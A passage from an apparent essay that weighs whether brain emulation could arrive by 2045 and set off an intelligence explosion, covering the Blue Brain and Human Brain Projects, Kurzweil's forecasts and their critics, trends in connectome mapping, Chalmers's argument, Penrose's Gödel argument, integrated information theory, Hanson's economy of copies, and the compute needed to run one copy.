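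Markram thought researchers could build a model without a complete map by measuring a sample of neurons, finding the rules by which they connect, and using software to fill in the rest. In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The team generated the connections from the shapes of the cells and rules about where their branches meet. Without further tuning, the model reproduced several results from experiments on real tissue. Critics replied that it did nothing that would be useful to a rat, since the simulated tissue had no senses, body or task.

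By then Markram also led the Human Brain Project. Orbiter reports that the European Commission awarded it €1 billion in 2013. That was the planned total over ten years, and the project cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow aims and its management. After an outside review, Markram lost control of the project, which shifted from simulating a whole human brain to building tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

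Neither project produced a working simulation of a human or mouse brain. The Human Brain Project did produce detailed atlases of the human brain, computers with brain-like chips, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that remained available after the project ended. It also supported computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors have tested as a guide to epilepsy surgery. Its defenders say a large scientific project should leave behind resources like these, and that people judge it instead by a speech its founder gave four years before it began. They also argue that trying to build a brain is the quickest way to find out which measurements are missing.

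The defence is fair about the money, but the forecast was still wrong, and the forecast is what matters to anyone trying to date a singularity by the progress of brain simulation. The project stopped pursuing a complete simulation well before the ten years were up, so its failure isn't a clean test of the idea. It does show that even a leading expert with an enormous budget could be badly wrong about how long the work would take. In 2009 Markram had no complete map of any brain larger than a worm's and very few measurements of human synapses, and neither gap was likely to be filled within a decade.

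### From small brains to human ones

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a more gradual route. Researchers would first collect everything they can about the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish: wiring, molecules, activity, and responses to interference, preferably all from the same individuals. From these data, they would learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine what it does. Then they would apply what they learned to the map of a mammal's brain, where nobody can record most of the neurons.

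The fly models give some support to this plan. Shiu and colleagues got useful predictions from one rule for all neurons, and Lappalainen and colleagues needed only 734 numbers for tens of thousands of neurons because cells of the same type behave alike. But when they grouped the cells into only three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those from random settings. A human model would probably need separate rules for a great many cell types, some of which have no counterpart in a fly.

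A more serious doubt is whether we can learn as much about people from their wiring as we can about flies. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that much of their behaviour comes from this shared wiring, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Modellers have had their best results with feeding, grooming and motion detection, which a fly does not have to learn. To copy a mind that can do science, they would have to reproduce either the learned strengths of trillions of synapses or the process by which a brain learns. The synapses in the fly models described here do not change with experience as the models run.

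In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in perhaps a few decades. The first estimate can be checked by 2034. A fly emulation would be convincing if the virtual fly learned to avoid a smell paired with a shock, and if silencing a neuron that was not used to build the model changed its behaviour in the same way as a real fly's.

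## Is brain science speeding up as much as the argument requires?

Kurzweil predicted a singularity in 2045. His preferred route to it requires brain science to accelerate, and he thought it would, much as computing had. Allen and Greaves thought the brain would get harder to understand as researchers learned more about it. Biologists have since recorded and mapped enough neurons to partly test these predictions. The amount of data is growing exponentially, but too slowly to produce a map of the human brain by 2045, and nobody has a good measure of how fast understanding is growing.

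### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil bases his law on feedback. He argues that people use the products of one stage of technology to build the next, so each stage comes faster than the last. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, but he expected a new one to take over each time.

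His best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century. That speed had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. In his simple model of this growth, W is what people know about building computers and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that people learn at a rate proportional to the power of their computers, dW/dt = C₂V. Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth is faster still.

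Progress in computing feeds back on itself because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Brain science has no obvious loop of this kind. Working out how the hippocampus stores a memory doesn't give a neuroscientist a better microscope. Physicists, chemists and chip designers do improve microscopes, so Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns may well apply to the tools of brain science. He needs a further argument to extend it to what researchers learn with those tools.

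Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. Early critics said it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time, yet it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule. Kurzweil explained that a project that has read 1 per cent of the genome is only seven doublings from the end, since 2⁷ = 128. By the same reckoning, the human cortex sample, at 0.00007 per cent of a brain, leaves about 20 doublings to go, or almost 30 if one counts only its 104 proofread neurons.

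### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves thought this kind of progress would be hard to achieve in brain science. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look, and have to keep revising their understanding. They expected this to end eventually, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics, but thought that for the foreseeable future the pace of progress would depend on powerful new theories. AI Impacts lists some of their examples of irregular progress, including the discoveries of the cortex's columnar organization and of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense activity.

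The neurologist Steven Novella explains in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) why the genome might be a poor guide to progress in brain science. The last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, but in other problems each small gain is harder than the one before. He suggests, only as an illustration, that each 1 per cent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the last. If tools double in power every year, they take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful. Researchers would then gain 1 per cent every 3.3 years, so their progress would be linear even though their tools improve exponentially.

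The law of accelerating returns and the complexity brake can therefore both be true. Whether brain science speeds up depends on how quickly its tools improve compared with how quickly its problems get harder, and nobody has measured that. Novella's example was speech recognition, which was giving diminishing returns in 2010 but improved greatly over the next decade, after engineers turned to large neural networks. Kurzweil could call this a new paradigm, while Allen and Greaves could call it a breakthrough whose timing nobody could have predicted from past trends.

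The genome project is a fair precedent for mapping a human connectome but a weak one for explaining how people think. Mapping a brain is like reading a genome in that one cubic millimetre of cortex is about as hard to image as the next, although software may fail to follow an axon that crosses many of them.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil's other reason for optimism was the small size of the genome. *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, Ganapati's Wired report on a talk Kurzweil gave in 2010, gives his calculation. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs of two bits each, or about 800 million bytes. Much of it repeats, so he thought it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or by his estimate a million lines of code. In the 2001 essay, he had put the brain's initial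 design at 100 million bytes. He meant that the genome limits how complicated the brain can be before it has any experience, not that we could work out the brain from the genome.

P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked this in two blog posts. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the genome supplies molecular tools and some rules for when to use them, but does not contain the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Understanding what it does requires knowing how it interacts with three other proteins, which biologists learned from experiments because they could not deduce it from RHEB's structure.

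In the second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that the information a process starts with does not limit its complexity if other things add information along the way. Nobody could work out how much code an operating system needs by counting the transistors in an Intel chip. Novella identified the senses as one source of the added information. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, and vision with two eyes develops only if both eyes see. He therefore thought it made no sense to talk about a brain before its interaction with the environment. Kurzweil had also argued that the cortex repeats one basic module about a billion times. Novella accepted the repetition but thought that each copy has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain.

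Kurzweil is right in a narrow sense. If development took in no outside information, the genome and the laws of chemistry would fully specify a newborn's brain, however intricate, just as a few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi. But the genome works only inside a living cell, so simulating development on a computer would also require programming its chemistry, which Kurzweil's million lines of code don't include. Engineers could skip development and write out the finished design instead, but that might be longer than the genome.

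A short program can still be hard to find, since there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes. Kurzweil told his audience in 2010 that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone had trained it and given it knowledge. The genome argument therefore covers only part of what an intelligent machine needs.

### Koch's ten million years

Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of Paul Allen's brain institute, tried to quantify the brain's complexity. Living systems have huge numbers of different parts that interact over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) argues that fully understanding such systems would require studying a large fraction of these interactions, by experiment or by computer.

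Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains Koch's calculation, which used the Bell number, the number of ways to sort a set of things into groups. There are five ways to group three things: all together, all apart, or any of the three pairs with the third thing alone. There are 115,975 ways to group ten things. Koch estimated that working through the interactions in a visual cortex of 2 million neurons would take about 10 million years, even if computers kept improving in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

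The size of the estimate is plausible if every possible grouping of the neurons might matter. The Bell number for 2 million has more than nine million digits, so computers would have to double in speed roughly 32 million times before they could check every grouping. But Koch himself explained that engineers who study a circuit avoid this problem by treating groups of components as modules and then considering only how the modules interact. Suppose that the 2 million neurons came in modules of ten, the modules in larger modules of ten, and so on. There would be about 222,000 modules of all sizes, with 115,975 groupings to check in each, for a total of about 26 billion, which a laptop could handle.

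Scientists would still have to find the modules. Ashutosh Jogalekar, the chemist who wrote the *Scientific American* article, thought it was far from clear how to define them and worried that they might change from moment to moment. The fly's visual system is encouraging because Lappalainen and colleagues could model it by treating cells of the same type alike. Nobody knows whether the human cortex can be simplified as much. Koch's figure of 10 million years is best read as the time neuroscience would take if the brain had no structure to exploit, but the brain clearly has some.

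### More data, but how much more insight?

David Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, accepts much of Kurzweil's case in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). He agrees that microscopes, scanners and sequencing machines are improving exponentially and that data about the brain are accumulating at a similar rate. But he objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with gaining insight, and he thinks understanding is growing only linearly.

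Linden's main example was the same genome project that Kurzweil admired. Biologists learned from the finished sequence that genes get duplicated more often than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than expected but regulate them in more complex ways. This was useful, but nobody could tell from the sequence what makes people human or how an egg becomes a baby. Linden thought most of the important ideas in genetics had come from small laboratories working slowly. He made a similar point about the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers found it a wonderful tool, but it had led to few sudden insights.

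Koch was more pessimistic, writing in a 2013 review of a later book by Kurzweil that data accumulate exponentially while "our understanding increases sublinearly", meaning that progress is slowing down. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes the review. He noted that basic questions about the circuits of the cortex, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had raised in 1962, were still open 50 years later. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet gives his impression that progress has been roughly linear in his own field and in every other field he knew even vaguely.

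These are experts' impressions rather than measurements. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Linden on his own blog, Overcoming Bias, that a claim about dates needs an estimate of how far the field has come and how fast it is moving. If 50 years of steady work had taken neuroscience 60 per cent of the way, it would need another 33 years, but if they had taken it only 5 per cent of the way, it would need another 950. AI Impacts made much the same reply to Allen and Greaves, and Myers had earlier made the same complaint about Kurzweil.

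Cannon (2011) accepted in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* that understanding of the brain grows linearly, but thought people could copy a brain without understanding it. If he is right, the growth of data matters most, and researchers have measured that growth.

### How fast the data are growing

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted how many neurons researchers could record at once with electrodes. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), the number had doubled every 7.4 years for five decades. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reports that the trend continued as Stevenson and Kording had predicted. A newer estimate in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), based on recordings made since 1990, puts the doubling time at 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging.

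The two methods record different things. An electrode times individual spikes to within a thousandth of a second. Calcium imaging, the main optical method, uses molecules that glow when a neuron is active. It covers far more cells but is slower. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* reported in 2013 that electrodes could record about 250 neurons, while a microscope could follow about 100,000 in a larval zebrafish, but only once every 1.25 seconds. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things, so a single curve for both methods can mislead.

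Zanichelli and colleagues allow for some of this by counting both the neurons and how often the instrument samples them. By that measure, recordings improved about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every two and a half years. Electrodes went from recording a few hundred neurons to several thousand, and calcium imaging went from a few thousand to about a million in the mouse cortex.

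*NeuroAI for AI Safety* projects that by 2035 calcium imaging should reach 10 million neurons and electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common. If these trends continued, imaging would reach all 86 billion neurons in the human brain around 2056, and electrodes would do so around 2155. The 2056 date is probably far too early, because imaging with light is limited in a large brain.

Mapping has also become cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. That is a 165-fold fall, or a little over seven halvings.

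### Two pieces of arithmetic

The dates below are arithmetic, not forecasts. They give the result if an old trend continued unchanged, which it may not.

The 1986 map of a worm's neurons had about 300, and the 2025 map of a male fly's has 166,691. That is about nine doublings in 39 years, or one every 4.3 years. Getting from the fly to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take another 19 doublings. At the same pace, biologists would finish a human map around 2106.

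At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To cut that to $1 billion, the price would have to halve 13 times, to just over a cent a neuron. If the price fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, it halved about every 5.3 years. At that rate, 13 more halvings would take until about 2094.

To map the whole human brain by 2045, biologists would have to double the size of the largest brain map about every 13 months, starting in 2025. That is roughly the rate at which Kurzweil said brain databases were growing, and four times the rate at which maps grew between the worm's and the fly's. To cut the price of a human map to $1 billion by then, they would have to halve it every 18 months.

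Each trend is drawn from only two points, decades apart, and the pace between them was very uneven. For much of that time few people were trying to map whole brains, and the tracing software that made the fly maps affordable is recent. If researchers reached Schons's target of about $1.40 a neuron for the mouse by 2031, six of the 13 halvings would take about six years. The other seven would take until about 2068 at the old pace. But a zebrafish larva's neurons are much smaller than those of the human cortex, so $100 is probably too low a starting price for most cortical neurons. The arithmetic is good evidence that Kurzweil's schedule needs a much faster pace than the historical one, though it is weak evidence on whether new methods can reach that pace.

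### How could anyone measure understanding?

The cost of a map and the number of neurons in a recording measure the inputs to brain science. Progress toward understanding the brain is harder to measure, partly because nobody has defined what would count as understanding it. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni distinguishes what all researchers know between them from what any one of them knows. Scientists could collectively have every fact about the brain without any of them feeling that they understand it.

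The closest thing to a measurement so far is how well models predict the activity of neurons. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, studies suggest that these predictions improve linearly as the number of recorded neurons grows exponentially. The studies add numbers to the pattern that Linden described. The models could still become accurate, because prediction scores have a maximum that steady gains can reach. If each doubling of the data added 3 percentage points, a model could go from 50 to 80 per cent in ten doublings, which would take 16 years at the recent pace of imaging. But the studies of parameter degeneracy found that a model can predict activity well for the wrong reasons.

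A better measure might be how often researchers correctly predict the effect of switching neurons on or off. Shiu and colleagues scored their fly model this way. If neuroscientists agreed on a fixed set of interventions in several species and tested their best models on it every few years, they could see whether their predictions were improving faster over time. Existing benchmarks such as ZAPBench are too new to show a trend.

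Counting settled questions would be a cruder method. One could check how many of the questions that Hubel and Wiesel raised in 1962 now have answers. But questions vary in size, and an answer often leads to harder ones, which is Allen and Greaves's complexity brake again.

Faster data collection may come to matter less. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected molecular biology techniques to make brain data so much easier to collect that the main difficulty would become interpreting it. The number of neurons recorded would then be a poor measure of how fast brain science was progressing.

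### Kurzweil's dates so far

Kurzweil made several forecasts about the brain with specific dates, some of which have passed. The last two in the table come from Linden's quotations or summaries of Kurzweil.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, detailed maps of the human brain | 2001 | 2020s | less than a millionth of one brain mapped |
| Nanobots able to scan the brain from inside | 2001, revised in 2005 | around 2030, then the 2020s | no such scan |
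| Every brain region understood in detail | 2005 | about 2025 | missed |
| The brain's basic principles understood | 2010 | about 2030 | not yet due |
| Virtual reality from nanobots in the brain | by 2011 | late 2020s | not yet due |
| Routine uploading of a person's mind | by 2011 | late 2030s | not yet due |

The forecasts about nanobots look the least likely to come true. Linden points out that a robot seven microns wide would have to push through brain tissue, where the gaps between cells are minute and contain proteins and sugars that carry signals. It would also need a power supply and a way to avoid the brain's immune cells, all without disturbing the activity it was measuring. A robot that stayed in a capillary, as Kurzweil suggested, would avoid some of the damage, but nobody has built one.

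Kurzweil's 2010 forecast is harder to judge. Wired reported that he expected people to reverse engineer the brain within about a decade. He replied that he had said two decades, and that he meant reverse engineering it well enough to understand its basic principles of operation. That deadline is five years later than the one in his 2005 book, and the goal seems less demanding. Novella complained that "basic functions" is so vague that Kurzweil could claim success at any point, and that one might argue scientists already understood them in 2010.

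Kurzweil also wrote in 2001 that reverse engineering was "only slightly behind" the arrival of scans and data on the structure of neurons. Researchers still have no full working model of the worm's nervous system 40 years after mapping it, which is strong evidence against this. The fly is better evidence for his claim, because Shiu and colleagues published their working model of its feeding and grooming circuits in 2024, the same year as the FlyWire map. But Kurzweil expected people to understand every region of the human brain in detail by now, and a model of two well-studied fly circuits is a long way from that.

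## Could a computer copy of a human brain set off an intelligence explosion?

A faithful copy of a human brain would think about as well as the person it came from. To set off an intelligence explosion, the copy would have to become better than that person at designing minds, and its successors would have to keep improving. The philosopher David Chalmers examined these steps separately, and his account suggests that copying a brain would produce human-level AI, but that surpassing human intelligence would take something more.

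### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that people will create AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. His argument allows far more time than Kurzweil's. Each step assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest prevents it.

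Brain emulation is one of Chalmers's reasons for accepting the first step. He argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts behave and interact according to laws. He also argued that people will be able to emulate this machine, and that the emulation will count as AI because it will behave much as a person does. To support the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain, he said that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That makes emulation possible in principle, but researchers are still far from having the scan of a human brain and the rules for its parts that they would need to do it.

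The second step is harder for a copied brain. Chalmers thought that AI would lead to AI+ if people made it by an "extendible" method, one that they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Emulation has the same problem, because making an already accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers concluded that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+" and would have to be combined with another method, though it might help people find that method sooner.

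He stated the third step in a form that doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Let G measure some ability, such as programming. Suppose that a system with more G can always create systems with proportionately more G. If the first machine has δ times as much G as its human makers, it can build a machine with at least δ times its own G, and after n machines G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 machines. But a faithful copy of a brain has the same G as the original, so δ = 1 and G doesn't grow, however large n gets. Someone has to improve the copy, or use it to find a better design, before the growth can start.

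### Is the brain computable?

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects the premise that a computer could copy a human brain, although he has worked on ambitious brain technology himself, including a brain-controlled exoskeleton and implants that gave rats a sense of infrared light. In a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles, he said that the brain "is not a mechanism; it's an organism". He said it evolved without a blueprint, through a long series of chance events that nobody could repeat, and that nobody can reverse engineer something they didn't build. He added that no algorithm can describe the brain, because people are as unpredictable as the weather or the stock market, and mathematicians have proved that some functions are not computable.

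The point about evolution doesn't rule out copying a brain, even though nobody could grow the same one again by replaying history, because a copyist needs to know how the parts behave now, not how they evolved. The point about prediction confuses realistic simulation with forecasting. An emulation has to behave as a person might, but it doesn't have to forecast what one particular person will do, just as a computer can simulate weather realistically without being able to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year.

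Nicolelis is right that the existence of computers doesn't prove that every natural process is computable. But to rule out emulation, he would have to identify something neurons do that no computer can calculate, which he didn't do in the interview. He also told Miles that text written by a computer would contain no metaphors or irony. Language models now produce both, which is a reason to be wary of his other claims about what computers will never do.

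The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose makes a more precise argument, developed from one that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Both arguments start from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of formal rules that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a mathematical sentence that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves. Since they are consistent, they can't prove it, so the sentence is true.

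According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas treated a computer as a set of formal rules. He argued that the computer can't prove its own Gödel sentence, but a person can see that the sentence is true, so the person must be something other than that computer. Adding the sentence to the rules would produce a different computer with a new Gödel sentence.

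Penrose applied the idea to all of human mathematics. Suppose a system F contains every method of proof that people could ever use. In a reply to nine critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) imagined a mathematician who wonders whether he is F. If he were, F would prove only truths. So would F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ would then be true, but F′ could not prove it. Yet the mathematician has just worked out that this sentence must be true if he is F, which F′ should also be able to derive. He therefore can't be F, and the same reasoning rules out any other system of this kind. Penrose concluded that conscious thought includes something no computer can calculate, and he looked for it in quantum physics.

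Chalmers had objected that a system of this sort can't consistently know that it proves only truths. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the system makes claims only about whether particular computations ever stop. An objection that Paul Benacerraf made to Lucas in 1967 applies more directly to brain copies. The rules that a human mind follows might be so complicated that nobody could understand them well enough to find their Gödel sentence and see that it was true. A mathematician who read the program of an emulation with 170 trillion synapses, for example, would have no way of telling whether it ever contradicted itself. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, but a second theorem of Gödel's makes that harder. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs.

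Even if Lucas was right, he claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A machine that couldn't recognize its own Gödel sentence might still be a superb chip designer. Penrose's conclusion would be a bigger problem for emulation, because if neurons depend on a process that no computer can calculate, a digital copy might fail at ordinary tasks too. Chalmers pointed out that engineers could then build devices that used the same process. That would still allow for an artificial mind, but not for a brain running on ordinary chips.

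So far, nobody has needed such a process to explain how neurons behave. The fly models described earlier predict feeding and motion detection with simple equations. They are weak tests of Penrose's idea, which was about mathematical insight, but they give no sign that computers can't simulate the basic workings of neurons.

### Does it matter if the copy is conscious?

Christof Koch and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi accept that computers could simulate a brain but doubt that the simulation would be conscious. They base this doubt on integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ. Φ measures how much a system as a whole shapes its own possible past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately.

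In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star. A star's mass bends space-time, but simulating a star doesn't bend the space-time around the computer. They argue that consciousness is also a real property of a physical system, so whether a computer is conscious depends on its own parts, not on the brain it simulates. Because each transistor influences and responds to only a few others, they suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ, whatever program it ran.

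In the theory, consciousness does not depend on behaviour. A feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, has a Φ of zero. Yet for a task of limited length, a large enough feed-forward network can closely match the output of a network with loops. One could be conscious and the other not, although nobody could tell them apart by their answers. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts that computers may in principle be able to emulate any function that conscious people perform, while experiencing nothing, or nothing like what people experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a small-scale case in which an ordinary computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a very different causal structure.

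Chalmers thinks a good enough copy would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The patient behaves normally throughout and says nothing has changed. If the finished electronic brain isn't conscious, consciousness either vanished when the surgeons replaced a single part or faded without the patient noticing. Chalmers finds both implausible. Murray Shanahan also uses gradual replacement in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), to criticize integrated information theory's view of simulated brains.

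A defender of IIT can accept that the patient wouldn't notice, because in that theory a system's reports don't establish what it experiences. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers has also questioned the theory's conclusion about computers, asking why an ordinary computer couldn't have some Φ above zero, since applying the theory means finding the parts and scales at which Φ is greatest. Tononi and Koch expected a computer to have a little Φ, but not to contain a single large system like the one in a brain.

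Whether a copy is conscious doesn't affect whether it could start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, like Good, defined intelligence for this argument as behaviour and the capacity for it. If an unconscious copy of a chip designer produced the same drawings as the original, a factory could make the same chips from them.

Beliefs about consciousness might still affect whether anyone makes or uses the copies. The known methods of scanning a brain finely enough destroy it, and people would have less reason to volunteer if they thought the copy would feel nothing. Those who thought it would feel something might forbid companies to edit it, run it around the clock or delete it. Chalmers thought that obstacles of this general kind, in which people or machines choose not to build more intelligent machines, were the most likely to prevent a singularity. He once discussed with cadets and staff at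 the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to stop such machines from being built. They agreed that it wouldn't, because another country might then build them first.

### Faster, more numerous or edited

A copy could outdo its original in ways that no living person can, most simply by running faster. A copied engineer running at ten times human speed would do ten years of thinking in one. Chalmers did not count this as greater intelligence, and Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would ever have a human insight. A sped-up human is more promising, though, because people already design computers and a faster person would design them sooner.

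Raising and educating a chip designer takes more than twenty years, but a company that scanned one could start a thousand copies the same afternoon, each with the same skills. It could restart any copy from a saved state if it became tired or went wrong. It could also choose whom to copy, so that every member of a team was as good as the best one. However, the copies would begin with the same memories and habits, so they would probably miss the same mistakes and might find fewer new ideas than a thousand different designers of equal ability.

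Neither method raises δ above 1, because each copy is only as good a designer as the original. Somebody would have to edit the copies, which would be easier to attempt in an emulation than in a living brain. Researchers could read the state of every simulated neuron, alter any synapse and undo the change if it failed, without the heat and scattered light that limit experiments on real tissue. They could run the same copy on the same test with and without a change, which nobody can do with a person. Chalmers thought such experiments might also greatly improve people's understanding of thought, and so lead to AI+ by another route.

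It is much less certain that any edit would help. Most of the familiar small chemical changes to the brain make thinking worse. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory, and lack of sleep stops the brain from storing what it has learned. Making someone much cleverer would presumably require much larger changes, whose effects would be harder to predict. The brain may also be at a local maximum, the mathematical term for a point where every small change makes things worse, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thought this unlikely, because there are an enormous number of ways to alter a mind, and designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design. He also thought it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the highest possible intelligence.

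Evolution also had to fit the brain into a skull and feed it. An emulation has no skull, so researchers could try adding neurons. But they would need to know how to connect the new neurons, and a map of an ordinary brain wouldn't show that. They might have to understand the cortex before they could improve it, even if they could copy it without that understanding.

### Hanson's economy of copies

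In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, the economist who answered Linden, works out what might happen if people could copy workers but not improve them much. He assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before other kinds of human-level AI and become cheap to run, then applies fairly standard economics.

Ordinary economies grow slowly partly because workers are hard to produce. Factories can double their machines in a few years, but each extra machine is worth less when there is nobody to run it. If factories could also produce workers, that limit would disappear. Hanson expects employers to copy a few hundred of the most productive people until competition among the copies pushes wages down almost to the cost of running them. He suggests that a typical brain emulation might think about a thousand times as fast as a person and that the economy might double every month or so, compared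 with about every 15 years now.

If the hardware for one copy costs P, and the copy earns s a month beyond its running costs and spends all of it on more hardware, then in a simplified calculation the number of copies doubles every 0.69 × P/s months. For the number to double in a month, each copy would have to earn back the price of its hardware in about six weeks, which is possible only if hardware is very cheap compared with the value of the work. The calculation assumes that earnings per copy stay the same as the number of copies grows, but Hanson expects wages to fall.

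Hanson's forecast does not depend on superhuman intelligence, since his ems are roughly as clever as the people they are copied from. Ordinary people could not keep up with an economy of ems, so its pace would resemble that of a singularity, but it would not be the explosion Good described, in which each mind designs a better one.

### Diminishing returns

Growth in speed and numbers might run out before it led to anything better. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Although the improvements never stop, their combined effect levels off at about 21 per cent above the starting point.

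Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can make large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who by most measures was not vastly more intelligent than an average person but helped to design the computer. This is good evidence that ability matters a great deal at the frontier, but weaker evidence that each improvement makes the next one easier, since later designers may face harder problems than Turing did. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because the same sort of induction would show that the singularity already exists. The induction's doubtful assumption is that gains stay proportionate, which Chalmers himself singled out as the most crucial.

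Unedited copies would be most likely to set off an explosion through speed. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, described the idea in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, summarized it in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which time the speed would be infinite if the laws of physics allowed it.

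The calculation assumes that designing a computer consists entirely of thinking. Engineers also have to build factories, etch chips and test them, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the etching. Suppose half of each two-year cycle is thinking and half is physical work. Designers who thought infinitely fast would still need a year for each generation, so the pace of progress would only double. They might find ways to shorten the physical work, but they would have to shorten it again in every generation to keep the series going.

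Adding researchers has a similar problem, because they duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. If output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many would produce ten times as much. That rule is only an example, and nobody knows how output would grow in a field staffed by copies. Chalmers also makes a weaker claim, which is reasonable, that even a small increase in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if combined with a large increase in speed. The possible increase in speed depends on the hardware.

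### What it would cost to run one copy

The 2026 forum post that estimated the price of scanning a human brain also estimates the price of running the copy. It begins with the more detailed of two scenarios from Zanichelli and colleagues. Each of 86 billion neurons has five compartments, and the computer updates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. By the post's account, each neuron then takes about 3.45 million operations a second, and each of 170 trillion synapses takes about 80,000. The total is

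(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

and the synapses account for 98 per cent of it. This is about 700 times Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power. It doesn't even include long-term plasticity.

The H100, a high-end Nvidia chip that many companies use for AI, can perform about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work. Running one copy of a brain at human speed would therefore take about 209,000 of them. The real number would be several times higher, because the chips couldn't fetch the data for every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second.

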